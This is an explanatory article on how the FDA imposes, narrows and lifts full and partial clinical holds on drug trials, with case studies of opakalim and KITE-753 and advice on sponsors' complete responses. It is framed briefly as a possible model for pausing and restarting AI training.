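# Partial Clinical Holds and Conditional Restart of Halted Drug Trials, and What They Suggest for AI Training

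## How drug trials are authorized and halted in the United States

Anyone in the United States who wants to test an unapproved drug on people must first file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA can object before testing begins, and it can later stop all or part of the testing by issuing a clinical hold, an order to delay or suspend the work. A halted trial may resume only when FDA notifies the company that it may proceed, and it often resumes with a lower dose, fewer or different patients, or closer monitoring. FDA has long used this procedure to stop risky research and restart it under conditions, so it may be a model for restarting AI training after a halt.

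### The application, the sponsor and the plan of the trial

The filing, called an investigational new drug application (IND), is legally a request for an exemption from the federal law against shipping a drug across state lines before FDA has approved it for marketing. A trial needs the exemption because the drug must reach clinics around the country. According to FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2023), a procedure for agency staff, the exemption's purpose is to let people receive the drug in a study. One IND can cover several trials.

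The sponsor is whoever starts a trial and takes responsibility for it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), known to practitioners as Part 312, a sponsor may be a pharmaceutical company, a government agency, a university or a single person. Sponsors usually don't treat patients themselves. They must choose the investigators, the doctors who give patients the drug, then monitor their work and keep them informed of new risks. A sponsor must also report any suspected reaction that is both serious and unexpected to FDA within 15 calendar days after deciding that it qualifies. If an unexpected suspected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must report it within 7 days after first hearing of it. FDA therefore depends on sponsors for much of what it knows about the running trials it might stop.

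Testing of a new drug generally passes through three phases, which can overlap. Phase 1 is the first use in humans, generally in 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers, and is mainly meant to show how the body processes the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a particular disease, usually in no more than several hundred patients. In Phase 3, researchers enroll from several hundred to several thousand patients and weigh the drug's benefits against its risks when used as doctors would use it. FDA's review of a Phase 1 plan focuses on safety. For the later phases, FDA also assesses whether the study is scientifically sound enough to support a marketing application.

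Part 312 lets the sponsor choose how to raise the dose in Phase 1. The usual method is to treat patients in small groups, or cohorts. In one common design, three patients receive the lowest dose and the investigators watch them for a fixed period. If none has one of the serious side effects listed in the trial plan, three more patients receive the next dose up. If one does, the investigators treat another three at the same dose before deciding whether to raise it. If two do, they stop raising the dose. Because the dose rises in steps, FDA can let patients continue at doses that earlier cohorts tolerated and forbid the next increase.

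A trial's protocol is its written plan. It states who may enroll, how many people the sponsor expects to treat, how the investigators will set the dose, the highest dose they plan to give, how long each person will take the drug, and which tests they will use to detect harm. Phase 1 protocols can be fairly flexible except where safety is at stake. A sponsor that wants to raise the dose beyond the protocol, lengthen the exposure or enroll significantly more people must first send FDA a protocol amendment and get an ethics board's approval. A change that removes an apparent immediate hazard, such as lowering a dangerous dose, can take effect at once, with notice to FDA afterwards.

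The investigator brochure is the sponsor's summary of the drug for the doctors who will give it. It covers the drug's effects in animals, the findings of earlier trials, the side effects to expect and the precautions to take. It is also the baseline for safety reports. A reaction counts as unexpected if the brochure does not list it, or lists it only in a milder or vaguer form. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, the death of a patient's liver tissue is unexpected if the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes. A brochure with too little detail therefore leaves doctors badly informed and changes what the sponsor has to report.

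### The first 30 days

An investigational new drug application (IND) takes effect 30 days after FDA receives it, even if FDA does not reply, unless the agency imposes a hold or tells the sponsor earlier that the trial may begin. FDA staff may send a letter or email headed "Study May Proceed", but the agency does not call this step "approval", according to the Cancer Consortium's *FDA Submission FAQ*. That word would be misleading because FDA has found no reason to stop the trial but has not found that the drug is safe.

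The default at this stage favors the sponsor, because the trial can start unless reviewers act within the 30 days. Reviewers at the biologics center aim, where resources allow, to request missing information by day 21, so that the sponsor has time to respond and the team has time to read the response. Once FDA imposes a hold, the default reverses, and the trial stays stopped until the agency lifts the hold, however long that takes.

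The 30-day wait applies only to the first submission. If a sponsor later adds a trial to an IND already in effect, that trial may begin once the sponsor has sent FDA the protocol and the ethics board has approved it. In practice, FDA controls these later trials through its power to issue a hold at any time.

In September 2026, FDA opened applications for a pilot program that leaves this arrangement in place but will pair 8 to 10 sponsors with research institutions (FDA, 2026). The institutions will help prepare INDs for first-in-human trials, and FDA will review the parts as they become ready. One aim is to resolve problems early so that fewer of these trials are put on hold. Wicks (2026) reported in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, a law-firm commentary on the proposed program, that the 30-day review would not change and would begin only when FDA received the complete IND. FDA's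 *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026) limited the outside institutions to advice and preliminary review, and in the final design FDA alone still decides on holds.

### Full and partial holds

A clinical hold can delay a proposed trial or suspend one that has begun. FDA must have a legal ground for the hold, such as an unreasonable and significant risk to participants. A hold may apply to one or more of the trials under an IND. The terms "full" and "partial" come from FDA's manuals, not the hold regulation. The drug center's manual, *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), defines a hold as full if it delays or suspends every trial under the IND, and partial if only some of the work must stop, such as one protocol among several or one part of a single protocol. Under the manual, a partial hold can also allow the trials already proposed to go ahead but delay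 any further trial until the sponsor has addressed the deficiencies FDA identified. The biologics center's manual makes much the same distinction but calls a full hold simply a "clinical hold".

Whether a hold is called partial or full depends on how much of the IND it covers, which can mislead. If an IND covers three trials and FDA suspends one of them entirely, the hold is partial, even though that trial has stopped for all its participants. If the IND covers only that one trial, the same order is a full hold. Readers therefore learn little from a company's announcement of a "partial hold" unless the company also says which trial, dose and patients are affected.

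If FDA halts a trial before it begins, nobody may receive the drug. If the trial is already under way, the investigators may not recruit new participants and put them on the drug, and they should take enrolled patients off it. Both the regulation and FDA's public guide, *IND Application Procedures*, make an exception: enrolled patients may continue if FDA specifically permits it in the interest of their safety. The exception exists because stopping the drug can also do harm, for instance to a patient whose cancer is responding and who has no other treatment left.

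Under a partial hold, these rules apply only to the part of the work that FDA has stopped. FDA might close the trial to new patients but let current patients stay on the drug, or allow treatment only up to a certain dose. Under the regulation, FDA ordinarily intends to take the first approach in one group of cases, such as when a loosely designed trial is drawing patients away from a well-controlled one.

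### Who decides at FDA, and under what law

Two FDA centers issue holds. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) handles most drugs, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) handles vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies. In both centers, reviewers in fields such as toxicology and clinical medicine make recommendations, and a division director decides. At CDER, a team leader who disagrees with a reviewer should put the reasons on file. Under CDER's manual, only division directors or acting directors may impose, keep or lift holds, and they may not delegate that power. At CBER, the director of the division that reviews the clinical study makes the final decision and signs the letters.

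The office that stopped a trial therefore also judges whether the sponsor has fixed the problems. It knows the file, which should save time, but it also has its own earlier decision to defend. A sponsor that disagrees with the reasons for a hold can ask the agency to reconsider.

The present IND rules date from March 19, 1987, and FDA has amended them many times. Congress wrote the authority to issue holds into statute in section 117 of the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act, signed on November 21, 1997. FDA published *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998) to bring the regulation into line with the statute. This amendment took effect on April 28, 1999, and set a deadline for the agency to respond when a sponsor asks it to lift a hold.

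### Stops that are not clinical holds

Sponsors often stop trials themselves. In a voluntary pause, the sponsor halts dosing or enrollment without an FDA order, and it can resume them, subject to the usual rules on amendments and ethics review, as long as FDA has not imposed a hold. Under a policy that CBER added to its manual in September 2023, if a sponsor reports a "safety stop" and is still investigating the cause, reviewers may skip the usual attempt to resolve the matter by discussion and impose a hold. The trial has already stopped by then, but the hold transfers the decision to restart from the sponsor to the agency.

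Many large trials also have a data monitoring committee, a panel of outside experts who examine the results as they come in, often including comparisons that the sponsor and investigators cannot see. The committee can recommend that the trial stop, continue or change, but the sponsor decides. A recommendation to stop still carries great weight, and a sponsor that ignored one made on safety grounds would risk a clinical hold.

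An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, can also halt research. FDA defines an IRB as a group that an institution designates to review research on people, approve its start and review it periodically. An IRB can suspend its approval if investigators depart from its requirements or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. The suspension applies to the sites that the IRB oversees, so in a trial where each hospital has its own board, one hospital may have to stop while the rest continue. Compliance with ethics review is a condition of using the drug in a trial, so a site whose board has withdrawn its approval must stay closed after FDA lifts a hold until the board approves the research again.

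FDA's most severe measure is to terminate an IND, which requires the sponsor to end every trial under it and recall or otherwise dispose of the unused drug. FDA generally tries informal discussion or a hold first. It must then propose the termination in writing and give the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem or explain. If FDA rejects the explanation, the sponsor has 10 days to request a hearing. A center director may terminate the IND immediately only if continuing the trials presents an immediate and substantial danger to health, and can reinstate it if the sponsor later shows that the danger is gone.

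If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year or more, FDA may declare the IND inactive, and after five years of inactivity it may move to terminate it. To revive an inactive IND, a sponsor must submit its protocols and a plan for the coming year, then wait up to 30 days, much as it did at the start. Sponsors can also withdraw an IND at any time without prejudice to a later filing, but if safety was the reason, they must tell FDA, the investigators and the ethics boards.

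### The two meanings of "complete response"

To get a hold lifted, a sponsor sends FDA a complete response to the hold letter, the written explanation that FDA must provide within 30 days of imposing the hold. CDER counts a response as complete when it addresses every deficiency in the letter, and its manual treats whether the sponsor has resolved them as a separate question. CBER counts a response as complete when it gives reviewers enough information to make a decision. If FDA asked for an animal study and a new monitoring plan, a response with only the plan would be incomplete. Adding the study would make it complete, even if the results were unfavorable and FDA kept the hold in place.

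A "complete response letter" goes the other way, from FDA to the company, and comes at a later stage. It tells a company that has finished its trials and applied to sell the drug that FDA will not approve the application in its present form. FDA's own staff documents mix up the two terms. CBER's manual at one point uses "complete response letter" for the sponsor's submission on a hold. The letters about marketing applications get far more public attention. FDA has been publishing them, and in July 2026 RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a news column from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported pressure on the agency to pause the practice. A headline about a "complete response" probably concerns a drug that FDA has declined to approve, not a trial on hold.

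## Deciding how much of a trial to stop

FDA needs one of the legal grounds in section 312.42(b) to stop any part of a trial. The ground also affects how broad the hold should be, because a problem with one doctor calls for a narrower order than a problem with the drug. FDA last amended the section in August 2009, and the text in the Code of Federal Regulations was unchanged as of June 16, 2026.

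### The grounds for a hold

FDA may hold a Phase 1 trial if it finds any of the following:

- Participants face, or would face, an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators named in the IND lack the training and experience to run the trial.
- The investigator brochure is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete.
- The IND does not contain enough of the required information for FDA to assess the risks to participants.
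- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the sponsor has excluded men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring.

A hold for missing information is easier to justify than one for unreasonable risk, because FDA only has to show that the sponsor has not supplied enough evidence to judge the risk. The ground about excluded patients is unusual because it allows FDA to stop a trial when the sponsor is too cautious about who may enroll. It has exceptions, for instance if another trial already admits the excluded group, and sponsors may still exclude pregnant women.

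The list of grounds for a hold does not include manufacturing defects, although FDA can terminate an IND over them. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, which explained the 1987 rules and answered public comments on them, FDA wrote that it could still put a trial on hold if a defect exposed participants to unreasonable and significant risk. The risk ground therefore covers many safety problems that are not listed separately.

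All five grounds also apply in Phases 2 and 3. Separate provisions cover special cases. For example, FDA can stop emergency research on patients who cannot consent if the research does not meet the conditions set for it. The same applies to expanded access, which is the use of an unapproved drug to treat seriously ill patients outside a trial.

FDA has the widest discretion over trials that are not designed to be "adequate and well-controlled", such as many trials without a comparison group. It may put such a trial on hold if the trial draws patients away from a better-designed one, or if there is too little of the drug to supply both. It may also do so if better-designed trials strongly suggest that the drug does not work, if another drug available to the same patients has shown a better balance of benefit and risk, or if FDA has already approved the drug for the same use in those patients.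 Finally, FDA may impose a hold if the sponsor of the better-designed trial is not diligently seeking approval, or if the head of FDA decides the study is not in the public interest. If a sponsor keeps running a trial after a hold on any of these grounds, FDA may terminate the whole IND.

### Why FDA can stop a poorly designed trial

FDA may also hold a Phase 2 or 3 trial if the trial's plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". Suppose a sponsor wants to show that a drug prevents strokes but plans to follow a small group of patients for only a few weeks. The drug may be safe enough to test, but the trial could not show whether it works.

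Before FDA adopted this rule in 1987, one commenter wanted it to cover Phase 1 as well, arguing that nobody can judge a trial's safety without judging its science. Several others wanted FDA to drop the rule because they thought the agency had no mandate to stop research over scientific weaknesses alone. Another objected to interrupting an expensive trial without a well-founded fear for the participants.

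FDA replied that people in such a trial would take risks for a study with no scientific or regulatory value. It also argued that a hold would save time by ending a trial that could never support approval. The argument about risk is stronger, because a sponsor can decide whether to waste its own time, but participants rely on someone else to check that the study is worth the danger. FDA chose the word "clearly" to put a substantial burden on itself. Reviewers must show that the flaw is critical to the trial's purpose, and they may not stop a trial over a trivial or easily corrected fault.

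FDA left Phase 1 out because it did not want to impede innovation at such an early stage. It accepted that some badly designed Phase 1 trials might go ahead, but thought this unlikely and not a significant danger, since it would still review those trials for safety.

### Trying to resolve the problem first

Before imposing a hold, FDA must try to discuss and resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. A risk can justify a hold without being immediate. For example, animal studies might suggest that a drug damages the liver after a year of use, when no patient has taken it for more than a month. FDA could hold the trial, but it would have time to talk to the sponsor first.

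At CDER, a team leader or more senior manager must take part in the discussion, and staff must document it. At CBER, the manual *SOPP 8201* (FDA, 2023) requires the branch chief in the relevant field to agree on the possible grounds for a hold before staff raise them with the sponsor. The reviewers then consider whether more information could prevent the hold or make a partial hold sufficient. For a new IND, they must send the division director a recommendation at least two business days before the 30-day deadline.

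FDA's requests at this stage are legally only advice. Unless the agency issues a hold, the sponsor does not have to change its plans or even reply. But a sponsor that expects a hold has a strong reason to agree to changes, such as a lower starting dose or an added blood test. Some limits on trials therefore come from these discussions and are never recorded as holds.

CBER's rule on safety stops lets staff skip this discussion when the sponsor has already halted the trial and is still looking for the cause. If the safety stop is the only issue, and the reviewers and their supervisors agree, the project manager can notify the sponsor without the branch chief on the call.

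The regulation does not contain this exception. It excuses FDA from discussion only if patients face an immediate and serious risk, which is hard to claim once nobody is receiving the drug. CBER's approach still makes practical sense, because there is little to negotiate until the sponsor knows what went wrong. But a sponsor that stops promptly can lose control of the restart without a chance to argue, which might make some sponsors slower to stop. However, a sponsor that kept treating patients after a serious reaction would risk a hold anyway, probably on worse terms.

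If discussion fails, FDA can issue the order by telephone. The order must identify the trials the hold covers and briefly explain the reasons for the hold. If CBER cannot reach the sponsor by phone, it sends the order by email or fax. It may then arrange a call to clarify the reasons, but the sponsor cannot use that call to contest them.

### Ways to limit a hold

When CBER considers a hold on an ongoing trial, its staff look at what they know about the drug and similar products, and the trial's phase and status. Neither center's manual contains a test for choosing how to limit a hold. The choice has to depend on the hazard, and FDA should let work continue only where it has good reason to think the hazard is absent or acceptably small.

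Stopping a single protocol makes sense when the hazard comes from something only that trial does, such as combining the drug with another medicine or treating patients with weak kidneys. A clean safety record in the other trials supports this choice, but only if those trials looked for the same harm. If just one trial monitors heart rhythm, a lack of reported heart problems in the others is weak evidence that their patients are safe.

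FDA can also stop part of a protocol, such as treatment above a certain dose or in one cohort. To limit the dose, it needs evidence that harm increases with the dose and that patients have taken the lower doses for long enough to reveal a problem. To stop treatment in one cohort, it needs evidence that the cohort's members differ from other patients in a way that explains the harm. Both are hard to establish in early trials because they have few patients. Suppose three patients take a low dose, three take a high dose, and one of the six has a serious reaction. Even if the dose made no difference, there would be a 50% chance that the patient was in the high-dose group.

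**One investigator or site.** A commenter in 1987 argued that it would be unreasonable to halt a study with six investigators because one of them was unqualified. FDA replied that it would ordinarily stop only that investigator's part of the study. It also revised the rule so that the first notice of any hold must state which studies the hold covers.

FDA's *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2004) later explained how the agency would respond to misconduct by investigators. Disqualifying an investigator generally takes many months or years, and that person may keep running trials in the meantime, so a hold can protect patients sooner. FDA considers how seriously the misconduct threatens participants and how certain it is that the misconduct occurred. Falsified safety data, unreported life-threatening reactions or the enrollment of patients at unusually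 high risk could justify a hold, while poor record-keeping alone usually would not. Preliminary evidence may be enough if it is credible and the risk is substantial.

FDA expected to use these holds infrequently. They can leave the other sites in a trial unaffected, but they can also extend to other trials in which the same investigator takes part. Limiting a hold to one site makes sense only if the fault lies with that site. If the sponsor's monitors missed falsified records at one hospital, FDA has reason to check whether they missed others elsewhere.

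**New enrollment.** FDA ordinarily intends to close a loosely designed trial to new patients, while current ones stay on the drug, if the trial competes with others for patients, the drug is scarce, or a better alternative exists. An enrollment hold can also suit a suspected but unconfirmed safety problem if current patients have tolerated the drug and might suffer by stopping. People who have not started usually lose less by waiting. An enrollment hold is a poor choice if harm builds up over time, because the patients with the longest exposure stay on the drug.

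**Future trials.** A hold on further trials makes sense when the missing evidence does not affect the current ones. A sponsor might have enough animal data to support one month of treatment but not the year-long trial it plans next. Without a hold, the sponsor could start the longer trial without another 30-day wait.

A partial hold is the wrong choice when the hazard reaches every patient. If the drug supply is contaminated, patients are in danger in every trial and at every dose. If the brochure omits a fatal side effect, every investigator who relies on it is misinformed about the risk. An unexplained death can also warrant a full hold at first, because FDA cannot reliably tell which patients are at risk until it has some idea of the cause. It can narrow the hold once the sponsor explains the death.

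FDA can exempt current patients from a full hold, so it does not need to choose a partial hold just because some of those patients depend on the drug. When a hazard is widespread, stopping everything and then making exceptions is safer than letting treatment continue and trying to list every danger.

### The 1987 dispute over notice and appeals

A hold takes effect as soon as FDA issues it. When the agency proposed the 1987 rules, several commenters wanted more protection for sponsors. One complained that FDA's promise to "attempt to discuss" a problem could mean anything from a casual phone call to a formal meeting, and asked for 48 hours' notice of a safety hold, longer notice of any other hold, and a right to speak with the responsible official before the hold took effect. Another accepted immediate holds where participants' safety or rights were at stake, but wanted FDA to delay any other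 hold until the sponsor had used every appeal, including a formal hearing.

FDA refused, arguing that the structure of the IND process required informality. A new trial could begin 30 days after the sponsor filed its application, and the sponsor could then change the trial significantly without giving FDA advance notice, so reviewers had to be able to act quickly. The agency promised to attempt a discussion in good faith, but said the form of that discussion would depend on how imminent the danger was and which staff were available on each side. It would not set a notice period in advance.

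FDA's argument is strongest for new trials. If a hold could not take effect until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, a trial with a serious design flaw could begin on day 30 and might finish before the hearing. The argument is weaker for a long-running trial with a design flaw and no urgent safety problem, where a few days' notice would do little harm and a sudden stop can be expensive. But the discussion requirement already gives most sponsors some warning, and a fixed notice period would keep participants in a trial that FDA believed was worthless.

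The commenters did win some changes. FDA agreed to explain its reasons briefly when it imposed a hold and to follow up in writing, but it gave itself 30 days to send the full explanation instead of the 15 it had proposed. A sponsor may therefore wait up to a month after its trial is stopped to learn exactly what it must fix.

### Opakalim: an enrollment hold over a finding in rodents

In September 2026, FDA stopped new enrollment in trials of opakalim, an experimental epilepsy drug from the US company Biohaven. The drug activates potassium channels that help calm overexcited nerve cells. Biohaven was testing it in two late-stage trials, RISE 2 and RISE 3, in adults who had at least four seizures a month despite taking other medicines. Participants added opakalim or a placebo to those medicines for 12 weeks in RISE 2 and 8 weeks in RISE 3. Biohaven (2026) had announced on June 30 that RISE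 3 had finished enrolling.

The hold was triggered by a metabolite, a substance the body makes as it breaks down a drug, that Biohaven had found in rodents. According to STL.News' *Biohaven Faces New Securities Investigation* (2026), FDA's hold letter was dated September 4, and the agency had decided that it knew too little about the metabolite to assess the risk to people. This reason closely matches the ground for missing information and is not a finding that opakalim is unsafe. FDA told Biohaven to enroll no new patients until it had completed more laboratory or animal studies.

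BioSpace's *Biohaven takes another hit as FDA pauses enrollment in pivotal trials* (2026) reported that more than 600 patients already assigned to treatment could continue. The hold had little effect on RISE 3, which was full, but it mattered for RISE 2, which was still recruiting and had been due to complete its main measurements in December. Even a hold limited to enrollment can be costly for a sponsor. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, expected a delay and thought that approval would probably also require a positive result from RISE 2. Alvarado (2026), in *FDA places partial hold on Biohaven’s epilepsy drug*, reported that Biohaven's shares fell by more than 10% on September 10, the day it disclosed the hold.

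Biohaven argued that the finding might apply only to rodents, which break down the drug differently from people. It added that more than 1,200 participants had taken opakalim and generally tolerated it well. That record makes a common, early side effect unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a rare harm or one that appears after years of treatment. If none of 1,200 people had a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400.

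The enrollment limit was a reasonable compromise, but it assumed that current patients could keep taking the drug at acceptable risk. Stopping an epilepsy drug suddenly can bring on seizures, so there was a case for letting them continue. But many may take opakalim for far longer than the main trials last. By June, about 95% of those who had completed the placebo-controlled period had entered an optional extension. If the metabolite causes harm that accumulates, these patients face more danger than someone who has not yet enrolled.

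On October 29, Biohaven (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that it was still completing the additional safety studies and still expected RISE 3 results by the end of the year. On December 3, Biohaven (2026) announced that SK Biopharmaceuticals, a South Korean company, had taken over the exclusive worldwide license to opakalim. The license change does not by itself lift the hold, and it is unclear whether the hold remained in place after October.

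### KITE-753: a voluntary pause that became a hold

KITE-753 is a CAR-T cell therapy, a treatment made from immune cells engineered to attack cancer. Kite, owned by the drug company Gilead Sciences, was testing it against diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a fast-growing blood cancer. Gibney (2026), in *Gilead reveals partial clinical hold on 2 CAR-T cell therapy trials*, reported that a voluntary pause in two studies had become a partial hold while the company investigated safety. Gilead disclosed the hold on its October 29 earnings call. Only FDA can impose a partial hold, although Gibney described Gilead as having placed this one.

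The order of events matches the situation CBER's safety-stop rule covers, although CBER may have discussed the problem with Kite first. Once the hold was in place, Kite could no longer restart the affected work on its own.

A hold on a CAR-T trial has less effect on patients who have already been treated. Doctors usually give the cells in a single infusion, and the cells can then multiply in the body, so there may be no further doses to stop. The hold can prevent new infusions, but treated patients still need monitoring for delayed reactions. In practice, an enrollment hold and a full suspension may therefore differ mainly for patients who have enrolled but not yet had their infusion.

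Whether stopping two studies was the right choice depends on what caused the problem. If the cause was something about the lymphoma patients or how those studies treated them, work in other diseases might safely continue. If it was the engineered cells, every patient due to receive KITE-753 could face the same danger, and a partial hold would be too narrow. The word "partial" implies that some work under the IND could continue, but does not specify which work. At the end of October 2026, the hold was in force and the safety investigation was continuing.

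## Preparing the sponsor's complete response

A sponsor can start planning its response while it waits for the hold letter, which can take up to 30 days. *Clinical Holds*, advice to drug companies from the law firm Goodwin, recommends using FDA's first call to ask whether the hold is full or partial, whether enrolled patients can keep taking the drug, and whether the concern is manufacturing or harm to patients. If only certain batches are faulty and the sponsor has enough unaffected drug, it can argue for a partial hold that lets treatment continue with that supply.

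The sponsor can collect medical and laboratory records in the meantime, but it should not file its response until it receives the official letter, as FDA officials advised at a public meeting on cell and gene therapies (FDA, 2024).

### Reading the hold letter

The hold letter must give the specific reasons for the hold and the steps the sponsor must take. FDA may also comment on matters that did not cause the hold, such as the statistics planned for a later trial. FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* (2000), which the agency still recommends to sponsors, requires staff to mark these comments as non-hold issues and put them in a separate section or letter.

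The sponsor should turn the letter into a checklist and split any item that contains several requests. One numbered deficiency might require an animal study, a justification of the starting dose and a new rule for stopping treatment. A sponsor that supplied only the study and the rule would leave the deficiency unanswered. The checklist should also record what FDA wants for each item, because FDA may ask for the results of a study or only for a plan to run one.

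If an item is unclear, the sponsor can ask the FDA project manager assigned to the IND, who will probably arrange an informal call. CBER may offer a call in the hold letter if the problems are complex. The center's manual limits that call to clarifying questions and excludes new information, test methods and data. A sponsor could ask whether a request for longer animal studies applies to every dose, but would need to request a formal meeting to present a new study and ask whether it would be enough.

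### Addressing a deficiency and resolving it

CDER considers a response complete if it addresses every deficiency, even if it doesn't resolve them, so the sponsor does not always have to do what FDA asked. The hold regulation in the eCFR allows a trial to resume when the sponsor corrects the deficiencies or "otherwise satisfies the agency" that the trial can proceed. A sponsor could therefore respond to a request for a new study by explaining why existing data already answer the question. Reviewers might reject the argument, but the sponsor would have addressed the deficiency.

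CBER's test is whether reviewers have enough information to make a decision. This is harder for a sponsor to apply in advance, because it depends on what the reviewers think they need. If FDA asks for data showing that a cell therapy is stable in storage and the sponsor sends only an argument that it should be, reviewers might find the response incomplete because they have no measurements to judge.

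The two tests will often give the same result, and the 2000 guidance, which covers both centers, uses the word "addressed". The safest approach is to meet both tests by answering each deficiency directly and giving reviewers enough evidence to check each answer.

CBER also recognizes a partial response, which the sponsor labels as partial when more data will follow. A response is incomplete if the sponsor presented it as complete, or did not label it, and reviewers find it inadequate. Neither starts FDA's 30-day clock. CBER can take up to 30 days to tell a sponsor that its response is incomplete, so the sponsor might not learn for a month that a report is missing. CDER allows its staff 14 days. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) described this limit as one of the changes in that year's revision of the manual.

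### Evidence for each kind of deficiency

After a death or serious reaction, the sponsor usually needs a causality review to assess whether the drug caused the harm. The reviewers compare the timing of the doses and symptoms, check whether the patient improved after stopping the drug, and look for other causes, such as an infection or another medicine. Their conclusions are more credible if the reviewers are independent specialists who do not know which treatment each patient received.

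The review should also compare the number of cases with the number expected without the drug. Suppose 50 patients take a drug for six months each, or 25 patient-years, and two develop pancreatitis. If similar patients normally have one case per 100 patient-years, the expected number is 0.25, and chance alone would produce two or more cases about 3% of the time. This suggests the drug is responsible but does not prove it, because investigators would also have noticed a cluster of any other illness. If the review does implicate the drug, the sponsor may still be able to show which patients are at risk and propose a trial that excludes them.

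**Animal toxicology.** Animal studies must support the dose, route and duration of the planned trial. A four-week study of a swallowed drug is weak support for six months of inhaled treatment. FDA's public examples of reasons for a hold also include poor-quality studies that are hard to interpret and leave a possible safety problem unexplored. The response should contain the full study report, including the highest dose that caused no harm and whether any damage healed after treatment stopped.

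If the sponsor believes a finding applies only to animals, it needs evidence of the biological difference between animals and humans. Biohaven, for example, could support its argument about the opakalim metabolite with tests on human liver cells and measurements of the metabolite in participants' blood.

The same dose can produce very different blood levels in different people, so the sponsor may need to model exposure as well as dose. For many drugs, total exposure equals the absorbed dose divided by clearance, a measure of how efficiently the body removes the drug. If a patient absorbs 100 mg and has a clearance of 10 liters per hour, exposure is 10 mg-hours per liter. If a patient with kidney disease absorbs the same amount but has a clearance of 4 liters per hour, exposure is 25 mg-hours per liter.

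Suppose animals showed no harm up to an exposure of 30. The safety margin is then 3 for the typical patient but only 1.2 for the patient with kidney disease. Halving the dose would double both margins. A response that gave only the average would hide the higher risk to patients with kidney disease. The sponsor should also compare the model's predictions with measured blood levels, especially if it uses the model to justify a dose that nobody has taken yet.

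**Manufacturing.** FDA may be concerned that a product contains a hazardous or poorly understood impurity, or that it will break down during the trial. The sponsor can answer with test results for each batch, an explanation of the impurity's source, an assessment of how much of it patients would receive, and stability data covering the whole trial. *Responding to a Clinical Hold*, a note from the US National Institutes of Health, warns that sponsors may have to change the manufacturing process. In that case the sponsor must also show that the new product is comparable to the old one, or the earlier safety data may no longer apply.

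FDA found that discussion could resolve most potential holds before it imposed them, particularly those over inadequate monitoring. A sponsor whose hold letter still cites a monitoring deficiency should check whether its earlier monitoring proposal was too vague. It needs to show that the proposed tests would detect harm in time. Suppose a liver problem becomes dangerous ten days after a blood test could first detect it. A test every 28 days would fall within that window only about 36% of the time, while a weekly test always would.

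If FDA objects that doctors or participants don't know enough about a risk, the sponsor should submit the revised investigator's brochure and consent form with the changes marked. It should warn investigators without waiting for the response to be ready. The ethics board must approve the new consent form before investigators use it.

Once the sponsor adds a reaction to the brochure, similar cases no longer trigger urgent reports to FDA. If FDA imposed the hold over that reaction, the sponsor can offer to keep reporting new cases quickly.

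The following table gives an invented example of how a sponsor might respond to three deficiencies in a 12-week Phase 2 trial of a drug taken as a capsule.

| Deficiency in the hold letter | Evidence in the response | Proposed protocol change |
|---|---|---|
| Two patients on 200 mg had signs of liver injury, and the protocol requires liver tests only once a month | Independent causality review of both cases; blood levels and liver results for patients at every dose | Cap the dose at 100 mg, test weekly, and stop treatment if liver enzymes reach a stated level |
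| Four-week animal studies do not support 12 weeks of treatment | Full reports of the four-week studies, with exposure compared between animals and patients | Limit treatment to four weeks |
| Some batches contain an impurity of unknown toxicity | Test results for every batch; an assessment of the impurity's toxicity | Use only batches below a justified impurity limit |

This sponsor has chosen to shorten the trial to the length its existing animal studies support, instead of waiting for longer studies. That might satisfy FDA about safety, but if the trial was meant to measure an effect that takes 12 weeks to appear, FDA could hold the shorter version because its design is deficient.

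### Whether to argue, accept a restriction or wait

A sponsor should be more willing to argue if the restriction would defeat the purpose of its trial or if FDA has relied on a mistaken premise. Vanda Pharmaceuticals' *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness* (2025) describes one such challenge. FDA had limited one of the company's protocols to 90 doses of tradipitant, an experimental drug. FDA generally expects longer animal studies for drugs that people will take for longer, but Vanda argued that motion sickness is a short-lived reaction that ends on its own, not a chronic or recurring condition. The agency accepted this argument and lifted the hold in December 2025.

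Vanda took an unusual route, however. The company filed a formal dispute, and CDER's leadership conducted an expedited review under a wider agreement between Vanda and the FDA. Fierce Pharma's *Vanda and the FDA make nice, agreeing to squash several disputes* reported that the agreement followed an appeals court victory for Vanda, which most sponsors would not have.

A sponsor with a scientific dispute ordinarily raises it first with the officials reviewing the IND. It can request a meeting with them and their managers, bring its own consultants and suggest that FDA consult outside experts, though FDA decides whether to invite those experts. If this fails, the sponsor can formally appeal to a level above the division that imposed the hold.

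Accepting a restriction makes more sense if the sponsor can still learn what it needs from the smaller trial. The sponsor can also argue for the original plan and offer a restricted one as a fallback. But reviewers may choose the fallback because it is safer, so the sponsor should offer only one it would be willing to run.

A sponsor that expects a restriction has good reason to propose it first. It knows the trial better than FDA does and can choose limits that do less damage to the results. The sponsor may also end up in a better legal position. Under the 2000 guidance, FDA lifts the hold if it lets the trial proceed as the sponsor proposed, but imposes a partial hold if it adds specific restrictions the sponsor did not propose.

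For example, a sponsor might amend its protocol to cap the dose at 100 mg, and FDA might then lift the hold. To raise the dose later, the sponsor would ordinarily need only another amendment and the ethics board's approval. If FDA had imposed the same cap through a partial hold, the sponsor could not exceed it until FDA lifted that hold. Sponsors therefore have an incentive to volunteer restrictions, and FDA has a reason to check how soon they plan to remove them, since it may have to act quickly to stop a later increase.

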